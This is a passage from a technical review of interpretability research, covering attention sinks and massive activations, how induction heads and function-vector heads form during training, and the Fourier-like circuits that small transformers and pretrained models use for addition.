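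Three models with standard heads and altered optimiser settings also reached a perplexity of 10.7, but between 21% and 57% of their heads had sinks, compared with 11% in the model with 512 narrow heads. Head width therefore seems to matter beyond its effect on overall quality.

This complicates comparisons between released models. For example, head width varies across the Pythia suite, so a difference in the number of sinks could come from head width.

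### Sinks without massive activations

In fully trained models, massive activations and attention sinks are closely linked. Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks, alternating between attention and MLP. Sun and colleagues found that block 4, an MLP, adds huge values to a few coordinates of the first token's vector, and that block 62 adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign. The values persist between these blocks because each block only adds to the residual stream.

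Block 4 creates them by amplifying one direction. For the first token, the block's gated MLP multiplies two functions that are nearly proportional to each other, so its output grows with the square of the token's component along that direction.

The normalisation step before the next attention layer then rescales the vector. Because a few coordinates are far larger than the rest, the rescaled vector is almost the same whichever token comes first. Later heads can therefore learn to recognise this fixed pattern and attend to it. Massive activations also supported the sinks in the three-layer toy model. When Guo and colleagues set the first layer's output to zero, the start token's vector returned to ordinary length and the sink in the middle layer disappeared.

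To find out whether a model trained without massive activations would still form sinks, Sun and colleagues changed the normalisation in their 7B model.

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each block (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Before and after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| After each block, and on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
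| DynamicTanh in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The extra normalisation limits how much one block can add to the stream. It cut the largest activation to 520, or to 92 in the query-key version, but more than 40% of heads still had sinks. DynamicTanh, which squashes each coordinate separately instead of rescaling the whole vector, led to even more sinks, with a largest activation of only 153. Sinks can therefore form without massive activations at 7B, as they did in the toy model trained with SGD.

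Massive activations don't require a gated MLP either. A model with an ordinary two-layer GeLU MLP instead had a largest activation of 3,369, close to the original figure. Even a model with only attention layers reached 637, apparently by building up the values over several layers.

The reverse case, massive activations with few sinks, fits the toy model less well. Sun and colleagues suspected that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby text, so they trained models with a loss that counted only predictions late in a long text.

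| Positions that count towards the loss | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

Sinks became rare while massive activations grew up to ten times as large. In the toy model, massive activations formed only alongside sinks. Both results could hold if a few sink heads are enough to drive the growth, since 1.2% of this model's heads is still about 12. The measurement may also miss some sinks, because it uses texts of 64 tokens and these models were trained without any loss on predictions that early in a text.

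### Do massive activations come first?

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, conclude that attention sinks are a consequence of massive activations, not an artefact of softmax. In Qwen3-4B, they traced these activations to layer 7, where a normalisation step and the MLP after it make the first token's vector hundreds of times larger. From then on, the vector points in nearly the same direction whatever the input. Strong sinks appear in the next layer.

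Their own results complicate that order. They also saw a sink in layer 7's attention, which runs before the MLP that creates the massive activation, and they attribute it to an already rigid direction in the residual stream. Guo and colleagues found clear sinks in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, before any massive activation. More fundamentally, the order of layers in a finished model doesn't establish what caused what during training. Softmax might make a sink useful to the heads, and the model might develop massive activations as a way to mark the sink token. The 7B models with sinks but no massive activations fit that account better than Shi and colleagues' view.

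In an intervention test, Shi and colleagues also zeroed some coordinates of the first token's attention input from layer 7 onwards, choosing those that normalisation amplifies most. Zeroing 10% of the coordinates weakened the sinks and slightly raised the average score on five benchmarks, from 64.4 to 64.9. Zeroing all of them cut the score to 37.9. Shi and colleagues infer that sinks are useful and that removing them completely does harm.

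That is true of a finished model that already relies on its sinks. After fine-tuning with all those coordinates masked, the model averaged 62.2, so most of the damage was avoidable. The gated 7B models, which had few sinks from the start, matched the standard model's perplexity.

### Adam's role at 7B

The claim from the toy model that Adam causes massive activations is harder to assess at this size, because Sun and colleagues trained their models with AdamW and did not try SGD. They did find that massive activations depend on the training settings. For example, turning off weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275, while the share of heads with a sink fell to 33.8%.

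When Sun and colleagues doubled the training budget, the largest activation fell to 1,848, although the share of heads with a sink rose to 63.3%. This fall doesn't fit the steady growth that Guo and colleagues saw in both the toy model and OLMo-7B. But Sun and colleagues compared the ends of two separate runs, which may have had different learning rates at the same step, so the activation could still have grown within each run. Their models also differ in design from OLMo-7B.

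Kaul and colleagues trained a 130M model with SGD, but their main kurtosis figures leave out the first token, where massive activations usually occur. To test whether the toy result holds at mid-scale, researchers could train the same model once with Adam and once with either SGD or a rotated version of Adam, then measure the first token separately. If the result holds, the version without Adam's per-coordinate scaling should still have sinks but no massive activations. Rotated Adam would be a less direct test than SGD because, like ordinary Adam, it keeps its steps large when gradients shrink. It would mainly show whether massive activations depend on the coordinate axes.

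## Induction heads and other learned attention patterns

An induction head must attend to the one earlier position that helps to predict the next token, which is harder than attending to any harmless position, as a dormant head does. Researchers have studied the training of induction heads more closely than that of any other kind, and have used toy models to propose two causes of their formation: repetition in the data and the difficulty of finding a useful attention pattern.

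### Two heads and a repeated name

Suppose the text so far is "Mira Voss sings. Mira" and each word is one token. A good guess for the next token is "Voss", even if the name never appeared in training. Two attention heads in different layers can together predict it. The first, a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and copies the token there into the residual stream. The second, the induction head, compares the current token with those copies.

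| Position | Token | Copy from the previous-token head | Attention from position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mira | – | Low |
| 2 | Voss | Mira | High |
| 3 | sings | Voss | Low |
| 4 | . | sings | Low |
| 5 | Mira | . | Low |

The current token, "Mira", matches the copy at position 2. The induction head attends there and raises the probability of the token it finds, "Voss". The rule works for any pair of tokens, so researchers can detect these heads with a sequence of *n* random tokens repeated once. The prefix-matching score is the average attention that a head pays, from each token in the second copy, to the token that followed it in the first:

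$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} a_{i,\,i-n+1}.$$

The circuit normally needs two attention layers because the second head uses the first head's output. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) also reports signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and passes on their positions, and the induction head attends to the position after each one.

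### Causal evidence in small models, correlations in large ones

Olsson and colleagues asked whether induction heads account for in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured this ability as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. In 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters, the difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means perplexity is about a third lower at the 500th token than at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models didn't form induction heads and developed little in-context learning.

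To go beyond a coincidence in time, the team changed the architecture so that one layer would be enough. Each head could blend a position's key with the key of the position before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where σ(α) is a learned number between 0 and 1. One-layer models trained this way did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. The team also removed individual heads from finished small models. In those without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads.

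They graded their own evidence by model size.

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The large series includes models of 200M, 810M and 2.7B parameters, all in the mid-scale range, but Olsson and colleagues did not test removing heads from them and had only about 15 checkpoints per model. Other pairs of cooperating heads might form at the same time as induction heads and contribute to in-context learning. The team considered this the most compelling alternative explanation, because larger models have more heads that could form such pairs.

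The measure is also a poor guide to differences between model sizes. A two-layer model and the 13B model end up with nearly the same score, because the larger model gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, before the measurement starts.

### Repetition as a cause

A model can often predict the next token either from an association memorised in its weights or from the context. Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences of images and labels to find out which data favour using the context. In-context learning emerged when the data were bursty (items came in clusters) and when there were many rare classes. Transformers trained on a skewed distribution of classes, like that of words in a language, could both memorise associations and learn in context. Reddy (2023) extended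 the work on burstiness with a version that could be varied continuously.

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) uses gradients to explain why these properties matter. Suppose 80% of queries concern common items, and a quarter of those come with an unusual partner in the context. Once the model has memorised the usual partners, its loss is near zero on 60% of queries, so training on them hardly strengthens the in-context route. Training on the other 40%, where the item is rare or the memorised answer is wrong, keeps strengthening it.

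Burstiness has a more direct effect. If the relevant pair appears *b* times in a long context, each copy supplies the same evidence, so the gradient towards an induction head is roughly proportional to *b*. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) reports that, in a related toy task, models trained on burstier data tended to skip the phase in which they memorise pairs.

### The difficulty of finding a sparse pattern

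Repetition explains why an induction head would be useful, but not why it appears so suddenly. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* that the slow part of learning is finding where to attend. They tested this on a task with a known correct attention pattern. The input is 16 random bits, and each of the 16 output bits indicates whether a fixed set of three input bits contains an odd number of ones.

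There are 560 possible sets of three bits. Attending to only two of the right bits does not reduce the loss, because two bits reveal nothing about whether all three contain an odd number of ones. In a one-layer transformer, the loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply. The team examined one of the drops and found that two heads had just learned the set for a single output bit.

They then added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct positions. The model learned even the version with sets of eight bits in fewer than 1,000 steps, after making almost no progress on it in 10,000 steps without the bonus, so the calculation that remained once it attended to the right positions was evidently easy. With 32 input bits and no bonus, the model failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps for nearly every set size except one bit or all 32.

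More heads helped, possibly because each one searches separately. At a fixed total width of 128, a model with 128 heads of width 1 still learned the parity task quickly. But a second task, in which the model had to infer a rule from context, needed wider heads. Induction heads may be closer to this second task. The right positions in the parity task never change, whereas an induction head must find a different position in every text. Baherwani and colleagues caution that patterns that vary with the text may behave differently.

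### Predicting when induction heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of 50M, 125M and 350M parameters on web text while varying two settings. The batch size B is the number of passages per update, and the context size C is the number of tokens in each passage. They added six Pythia models from 70M to 6.9B and fitted the number of updates U at which the best prefix-matching score starts to rise:

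$$U = \frac{e^{13.263}}{B^{0.369}\,C^{0.616}}.$$

The total number of tokens seen by then is U × B × C. The table compares the formula with averages over three seeds of the 50M model.

| Batch size | Context size | Predicted updates | Observed updates | Observed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 16,000 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,800 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,900 | 3,200 | 53 million |
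| 16 | 2,048 | 1,900 | 2,900 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 810 | 426 million |

With larger batches and contexts, induction heads form after fewer updates but more tokens. For Pythia, with a batch of 1,024 sequences and a context of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 410 updates, or 860 million tokens.

The predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates the fit. Both counts include the number of tokens per update, which ranges from about 500 to 2 million, so they would correlate strongly even if the formula were mediocre. A fairer check is to predict the number of updates for models left out of the fit, where the formula explained 77% to 93% of the variation on a logarithmic scale, which is still good.

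Model size made no significant difference. The estimate for its exponent was −0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.130 to 0.125, so a model ten times as large could need anywhere from 26% fewer updates to 33% more. This interval rules out a large effect of size but not a modest one. Above 350M parameters, the evidence comes only from Pythia. Its models all use the same batch and context size, but the larger ones use lower learning rates. Its early checkpoints are also far apart, at steps 256, 512 and 1,000.

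Context size seems to have the opposite effect in language models from the one in toy models. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that longer contexts slow the formation of induction heads, and the toy tasks of Baherwani and colleagues also became harder as sequences grew. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that longer passages of natural text can make up for the harder search by providing more tokens per update and more repeated pairs. Part of the conflict also comes from how training time is measured, since increasing the context from 64 to 2,048 tokens made the heads appear seven times sooner in updates but more than four times later in tokens.

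### How much repetition is enough?

Aoyama and colleagues split burstiness into two quantities, frequency and reliability, to study repetition in language. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the passage. Reliability is how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as before. In "red fox saw red fox and red hen", three of the eight tokens are repeats (the second "red", the second "fox" and the third "red"), so frequency is 3/8. Only the second "red" is followed by the same token as before, so reliability is 1/3.

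They first sorted natural passages of 64 tokens by whether they contained any repeated pair. A larger share of passages with repeats produced stronger induction heads but did not clearly change when the heads started to form. When only 30% of passages had a repeat, no induction heads formed.

For finer control, they generated text from the word-pair statistics of web pages, imposed chosen values of the two quantities, and trained 60 models. Their fitted boundary between success and failure is

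$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

Induction heads form only above a certain reliability, which is the share of repeated tokens that begin a repeated pair. This threshold is 0.89 when 1% of tokens are repeats, 0.37 at 10%, and 0.20 at 50%. Reliability matters more than the total number of repeated pairs. Induction heads formed when 10% of tokens were repeats and reliability was 0.5, but not when 50% were repeats and reliability was 0.1, although 5% of tokens began a repeated pair in both cases.

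A third experiment used fully artificial text. When each token was drawn independently of the one before, even very frequent and reliable repetition didn't produce heads with a high prefix-matching score. The skewed word frequencies that Chan and colleagues had found important mattered only near the boundary. At a repetition frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only when the text had both skewed word frequencies and groups of tokens with similar successors.

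The repetition experiments are direct evidence that repetition causes induction heads in language-like data. They also refine the toy claim by separating how often tokens recur from how predictably they recur. But every model tested had two layers and 50M parameters, so they were all below the mid-scale range.

### Deleting and inserting repetitive text

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, approached the same question from the other direction. They asked which passages in Pythia's real training text had done most to build its induction heads. For each passage *z*, they estimated how much extra weight on it would change a head's score *f*:

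$$I(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

L(*z*) is the loss on passage *z*, H describes the curvature of the loss, and all gradients are taken with respect to the head's own parameters. I(*z*) is large if training on *z* moves those parameters in a direction that raises the head's score.

The team then retrained Pythia models of 14M, 31M, 70M and 160M parameters through the period in which induction heads form. Deleting the most influential passages, at most 10% of the data, made the heads form later, and duplicating them made the heads form earlier. Doing the same to equally many random passages had little effect. The most influential passages included XML, LaTeX, code, database records and meaningless strings such as "Aczg" repeated over and over.

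Repetitive text seems to affect how quickly the heads form more than the final result. Models with deletions and models with duplications eventually reached similar scores. In the 14M model, the heads kept developing even when the team blocked learning from a random 95% of the passages in the window. Influential passages were spread evenly through training, so the sudden rise doesn't come from a burst of useful text. Chen and colleagues conclude that evidence accumulates steadily until the head forms.

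Finally, the researchers gave 2,000 influential passages from the 14M model to a language model, which extracted the patterns and wrote programs to generate more text with those patterns. They inserted the synthetic text while training models of all four sizes and compared the induction scores at the end of the insertion period.

| Model trained | Source of the patterns | Score without synthetic text | Score with it |
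|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 14M | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31M | 14M | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70M | 14M | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160M | 14M | 0.508 | 0.558 |
| 160M | 160M | 0.508 | 0.521 |

Patterns found with the 14M model worked better on the 160M model than patterns found with the 160M model itself. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the data that drive induction heads don't depend on scale. An elevenfold range that barely reaches mid-scale is weak evidence for such a general claim. The table also compares the synthetic text only with ordinary training text, not with equally artificial text that lacks repetition, so it doesn't show whether repetition itself caused the effect. The team also traced influential training passages for the 1B and 7B OLMo-2 models but did not retrain those models.

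### Ten seeds and a transplant

If learning a pattern depends on luck, copies of a model that differ only in their random seed should learn it at different times. Baherwani and colleagues tested this with ten seeds each of Pythia 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M. They gave the models prompts such as a list of numbers that starts to repeat, and found the first checkpoint at which the correct token was the most likely.

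The timing varied widely between seeds. Some of the smallest models never learned to complete the repeated list, but all ten copies at 160M and at 410M did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. Most copies at around the size of GPT-2 Small (124M) could not do a harder task, working out which of two named people receives an object.

The team then tested whether the model had failed earlier because it lacked the right attention patterns. They recorded the patterns in the first checkpoint that gave the right answer and imposed them on the checkpoint before it, leaving everything else unchanged. They set aside heads that were only turning into attention sinks and ranked the rest by how much each transplant helped. Transplanting the patterns of the top 16 heads recovered most of the missing probability. In the list task, these heads included a previous-token head and a copying head,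 which together form the induction circuit.

The earlier checkpoint could therefore already use the information once its heads attended to the right positions. This is strong evidence about what changes just before the ability appears, but only over a short stretch of training, usually 1,000 steps. The transplanted pattern was also computed on the test prompt itself, so it picks out the right positions for that prompt and may not reflect a general skill. Across different prompts for the list task in Pythia 410M, the sets of 16 heads overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for random sets.

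The random timing doesn't necessarily contradict Aoyama and colleagues, whose three seeds typically differed by less than 20% in the timing of induction heads, because the two teams measured different things. A model's best induction head can start to form at the usual time while the probability of one particular answer takes much longer to exceed that of the alternatives. Baherwani and colleagues also found that a simpler repetition, completing "atten" with "tion" after an earlier "attention", emerged early even in small models.

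The findings on whether larger models learn sooner are harder to reconcile. Trott found that attention to the preceding token rises earlier in larger Pythia models, which supports Baherwani and colleagues because the induction circuit depends on heads that attend this way. The formula is also uncertain enough to allow a modest advantage for larger models. Pythia 1.0B has only 128 heads, while the 410M model has 384. If larger models learn sooner because they have more heads, the 1.0B model should learn later than its size suggests, but nobody appears to have tested this.

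In a small retraining test, Baherwani and colleagues trained 160M-parameter models on artificial data before ordinary text. The artificial data was either sequences of matching brackets or patterns generated by simple local rules. With either kind, the "attention" type of repetition tended to emerge sooner in four seeds, even counting the extra tokens. The ability to continue numbered lists did not consistently emerge sooner.

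Most of the experiments that changed something in training used models too small to count as mid-scale.

| Ingredient changed | Team | Models below 100M | Mid-scale models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys blended with their neighbours | Olsson and colleagues | One- and two-layer models | None |
| Batch and context size | Aoyama and colleagues | 50M | 125M, 350M |
| Frequency and reliability of repeats | Aoyama and colleagues | 50M | None |
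| Influential or synthetic passages | Chen and colleagues | 14M, 31M, 70M | 160M |
| Artificial data before text | Baherwani and colleagues | None | 160M |

None of these retraining tests used models larger than 350M parameters. For the rest of the mid-scale range, the evidence on how induction heads form comes from observing checkpoints of unaltered models.

### Removing induction heads from Qwen2.5

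Larger models are easier to study once they are trained. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5 models of 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B on random tokens arranged in blocks, such as *abc*, *bca* and *cba*, that repeat in shuffled order. A basic induction head isn't enough because *c* is followed by *a* in *bca* but by *b* in *cba*, so the model has to identify which block it is in.

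All three models learned to predict these sequences from context. When the team set the output of every induction head to zero, accuracy fell to chance in the 0.5B and 1.5B models. It also dropped severely in the 3B model but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

The 3B result could mean that larger models have a second way to solve the task, or that the test for induction heads missed a few in the 3B model. The experiment used only one model at each of three sizes, so it can't separate these explanations or establish a threshold.

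Some induction heads in later layers did more than match the last token. In the 1.5B model, one attended mainly to successors from the right kind of block, apparently using information from earlier heads. After the team removed a previous-token head in the preceding layer, this head still attended to successors but almost completely lost its preference for the right kind of block. In a sentence about San Antonio and San Francisco, another later-layer induction head attended more to the city that fitted the context, while one in an early layer attended to both about equally.

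The two-head circuit thus persists up to at least 1.5B parameters, with additions that the simplest toy model doesn't need. Olsson and colleagues saw something similar in their 13B model, which is above the mid-scale range. One head that passed their strict test on random tokens also attended to matching words across English, French and German.

### Heads that represent the task

In-context learning often involves no literal repetition. In a few-shot prompt such as "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:", the answer "slow" has not appeared before. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task, in this case "give the opposite".

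To identify these heads, they first averaged each head's output over many correct prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in new prompts, so that the examples no longer revealed the task, and replaced the head's output with that average. The head's function-vector score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer.

The study covered 12 models from 70M to 7B parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. Induction heads and function-vector heads were mostly distinct. Seven models had no overlap between the top 2% of heads of each kind, and the others had 5% to 15%. But the two scores were related, since top function-vector heads usually ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

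That relation can make the results of a removal experiment misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the strongest induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. Most of this effect disappeared when they spared any head that was also among the top function-vector heads. In models above 1B parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy severely when the top induction heads were spared, and the gap between the effects of removing the two kinds widened with model size. In the 70M model, the effects were similar.

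This is one of the clearest changes with size for any specialised unit, but there are reasons for caution. The 70M model has only 48 heads, so its top 2% is a single head, compared with about 20 in the 6.9B model. Head width may matter too, since Pythia 1B and 1.4B, which have unusually wide heads for their size, had the highest function-vector scores. Adding the stored task vectors to uninformative prompts recovered most of the lost accuracy in most of the other models, but not in Pythia 2.8B, which has narrow heads. The function-vector scores showed no clear trend with size, even though the effects of removing heads did.

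Induction heads remain useful in models above 1B parameters. Yin and Steinhardt also used the loss-based measure of Olsson and colleagues, and the result reversed. In models above 345M, removing induction heads reduced the benefit of long context more than removing function-vector heads did, though this difference shrank with size. Using a similar measure, Chen and colleagues found that in-context learning improved when induction heads formed sooner and worsened when they formed later. Their result supports a causal role for induction heads in using repeated text, but not necessarily in few-shot tasks. The tests on Qwen2.5 are consistent with this distinction, because their sequences consist entirely of repeats.

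In all seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores at first and lost them as their new role developed. No head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may help the more abstract function-vector mechanism develop, but some function-vector heads never had a high induction score. To test this, researchers could retrain a model with influential passages deleted to delay induction heads, as Chen and colleagues did, and continue past step 16,000 to see whether function-vector heads are also late.

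### Does in-context learning fade?

Aaditya Singh, Chan and colleagues reported in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) that in some toy models, in-context learning emerges and then disappears if training continues. If the same happened in language models, an induction head's absence from a finished model would be weak evidence that it had never formed. Some of the same researchers later examined how the circuit forms in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024).

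Neither Olsson and colleagues nor Yin and Steinhardt saw such a loss during pretraining. Olsson and colleagues found that the benefit of long context stayed roughly constant after its early jump, in models from 13M to 13B parameters. Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy kept rising gradually to the end of training in every Pythia model, including the 70M model, which had the most training for its size and so the most opportunity to switch from reading context to relying on memory. Van der Wal and colleagues did see accuracy fall late in training in small Pythia models, but their measure was not designed to isolate in-context learning.

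Average scores for the top induction heads levelled off or declined slightly, and the heads that became function-vector heads lost much of their induction behaviour. So a unit can lose some of its specialised behaviour while the ability it once supported continues to improve.

The results may differ from those in the toy models because natural text keeps supplying pairs that a model can't have memorised, such as the name of a new character in a story. If so, training should continue to support the in-context route, by the gradient argument from the toy models. Neither team tested this explanation by varying how much of the text a model could memorise. Olsson and colleagues also point out that a constant loss difference can hide a change of mechanism. Loss at the 50th token keeps improving, so the model may need new mechanisms later in training to maintain the same gap at the 500th.

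## Arithmetic circuits: from modular addition to pretrained models

When a task has only a few thousand possible questions, a network can memorise the answers, and some small networks do so long before they learn the general rule. Modular addition is the best-understood example. Researchers have worked out nearly the whole calculation that a small transformer performs, and pretrained language models represent numbers in a similar form. It is much less clear whether that form has the same cause in the small transformer and the pretrained models.

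### Adding numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and output the remainder after division by 113. For 50 + 80, the answer is 130 − 113 = 17. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

The trained network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles and looks for the answer with the matching angle. At frequency *k*, the number *a* has the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113, so adding 113 always makes a whole number of turns. The embeddings supply the sine and cosine of each angle, and the attention and MLP layers combine them using two identities:

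$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

At *k* = 14, leaving out whole turns, 50 has an angle of 70.1° and 80 has an angle of 328.1°. The identities give

$$\cos = 0.341\times 0.849 - 0.940\times(-0.528) = 0.79,$$

$$\sin = 0.940\times 0.849 + 0.341\times(-0.528) = 0.62,$$

which are the cosine and sine of 38.2°, the angle for 17.

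Each candidate answer *c* then gets a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 if *c* is right. One frequency isn't enough, because at *k* = 14 the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998. It is eight steps from the right answer, 17, and eight steps at this frequency make 112/113 of a turn. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined mainly uses five frequencies. If all five count equally, the scores are as follows.

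| Candidate | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The specialised units here are neurons, each tuned to a single frequency. For 433 of the 512 MLP neurons, a short formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained over 85% of the variation in activity. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%.

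Because the modulus, 113, is prime, no frequency is inherently better than another. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the features that emerge in a two-layer network to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, a term that usually refers to luck in the random starting weights. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier teams also got different circuits by changing the architecture or training settings.

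### Why the rule appears late

The network soon answered every training pair correctly, but it failed on most other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training set (epochs). This delay between fitting the training data and generalising is called grokking.

Nanda and colleagues found that the change was less sudden inside the network. For about the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised answers without using the five frequencies. Over the next 8,000, it came to depend on them even for pairs it had already memorised, while its test loss stayed high. The test loss fell only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorised answers faded.

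They attribute the change to weight decay, which controlled the degree of superposition in toy autoencoders but has another role here. Both solutions fit the training pairs, but the one based on angles needs smaller weights, so weight decay favours it even after the training loss is close to zero. Generalisation took much longer with less weight decay, and never happened without weight decay or another form of regularisation. When the training set was large enough, the delay disappeared and the losses on training and test pairs fell together.

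Model size also affects the delay. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small two-layer transformers on modular division. They separately measured how long each model took to generalise and how long it took to memorise random answers containing the same amount of information. Memorising time depended mainly on *f*, the share of the model's storage capacity that the data would fill:

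$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.1\,e^{11.1 f}\ \text{epochs}.$$

A model takes about 3,100 epochs to memorise data that fill half its capacity, but 37 epochs if the data fill a tenth. Larger models therefore memorise the same data much faster, while their generalising time falls less steeply. The smallest models that could learn the task generalised without delay, and consistent grokking began near the size at which memorising became faster than generalising. The fitted curves predicted that no model size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. For the primes 197 and 199, no size that Song and Ye tried showed a delay in all ten seeds.

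These results make it hard to say what the toy model implies for language models. Larger models memorise faster, which favours a delay, but pretraining uses far more data, most of it only once, which should remove the delay. Simple sums may be an exception, since web text probably repeats many of them.

### Short periods for the last digit, long ones for size

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, looked for similar waves in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it to add numbers up to 260, and it answered 99.7% of the test questions correctly. They broke the scores each layer adds to the possible answers into waves along the number line. Waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out.

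Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, so the waves have a different function from those in the toy model. For 15 + 93, a wave with period 2 raises the scores of all even numbers, and one with period 10 can favour numbers ending in 8. Waves with long periods raise the scores of numbers near 108. The approximate size and the last digit together determine the answer.

To test this, Zhou and colleagues filtered either the short periods (about 10 or less) or the longer ones out of the layers' outputs. The table shows the accuracy after each type of filtering.

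| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short periods | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |
| Long periods | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |

The model evidently needs both long-period and short-period waves. Its MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention contributes more to the last digit. Removing the long-period waves from the MLPs produced errors of 10, 50 or 100, and removing the short-period waves from attention produced errors smaller than 6.

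Other results suggest that pretraining, rather than fine-tuning, supplied most of this mechanism. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on the same sums from random starting weights, it reached 94.4% accuracy and showed no such waves. The 124M-parameter GPT-2 reached only 54% from scratch, but 100% with all five random seeds when it started with the pretrained token embeddings and kept them fixed. So something in ordinary text gave the embeddings a form useful for addition. The toy network, by contrast, developed its waves while learning to add.

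### A helix in three models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J (6B), Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning them. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the models scored 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% respectively. They described the residual-stream vector for a number *a* using nine quantities: *a* itself, and a sine and a cosine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a generalised helix because it combines circles with a straight line.

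To test whether the model uses the helix, they gave the model a sum with a different first number, replaced that number's vector with the helix fitted for *a*, and measured how much this raised the score of the correct answer to *a* + *b*. In GPT-J, inserting the model's full original vector for *a* raised the score by 8.34 at the most effective layer. The helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much, and an ordinary polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the result isn't just due to the formula's flexibility.

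In GPT-J, a few attention heads copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for *a* + *b*, and later layers convert it into an answer. About 1% of the MLP neurons were enough for 80% of the prompts. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the input of each of these neurons with values from a fitted periodic formula, the model kept about 75% of its performance.

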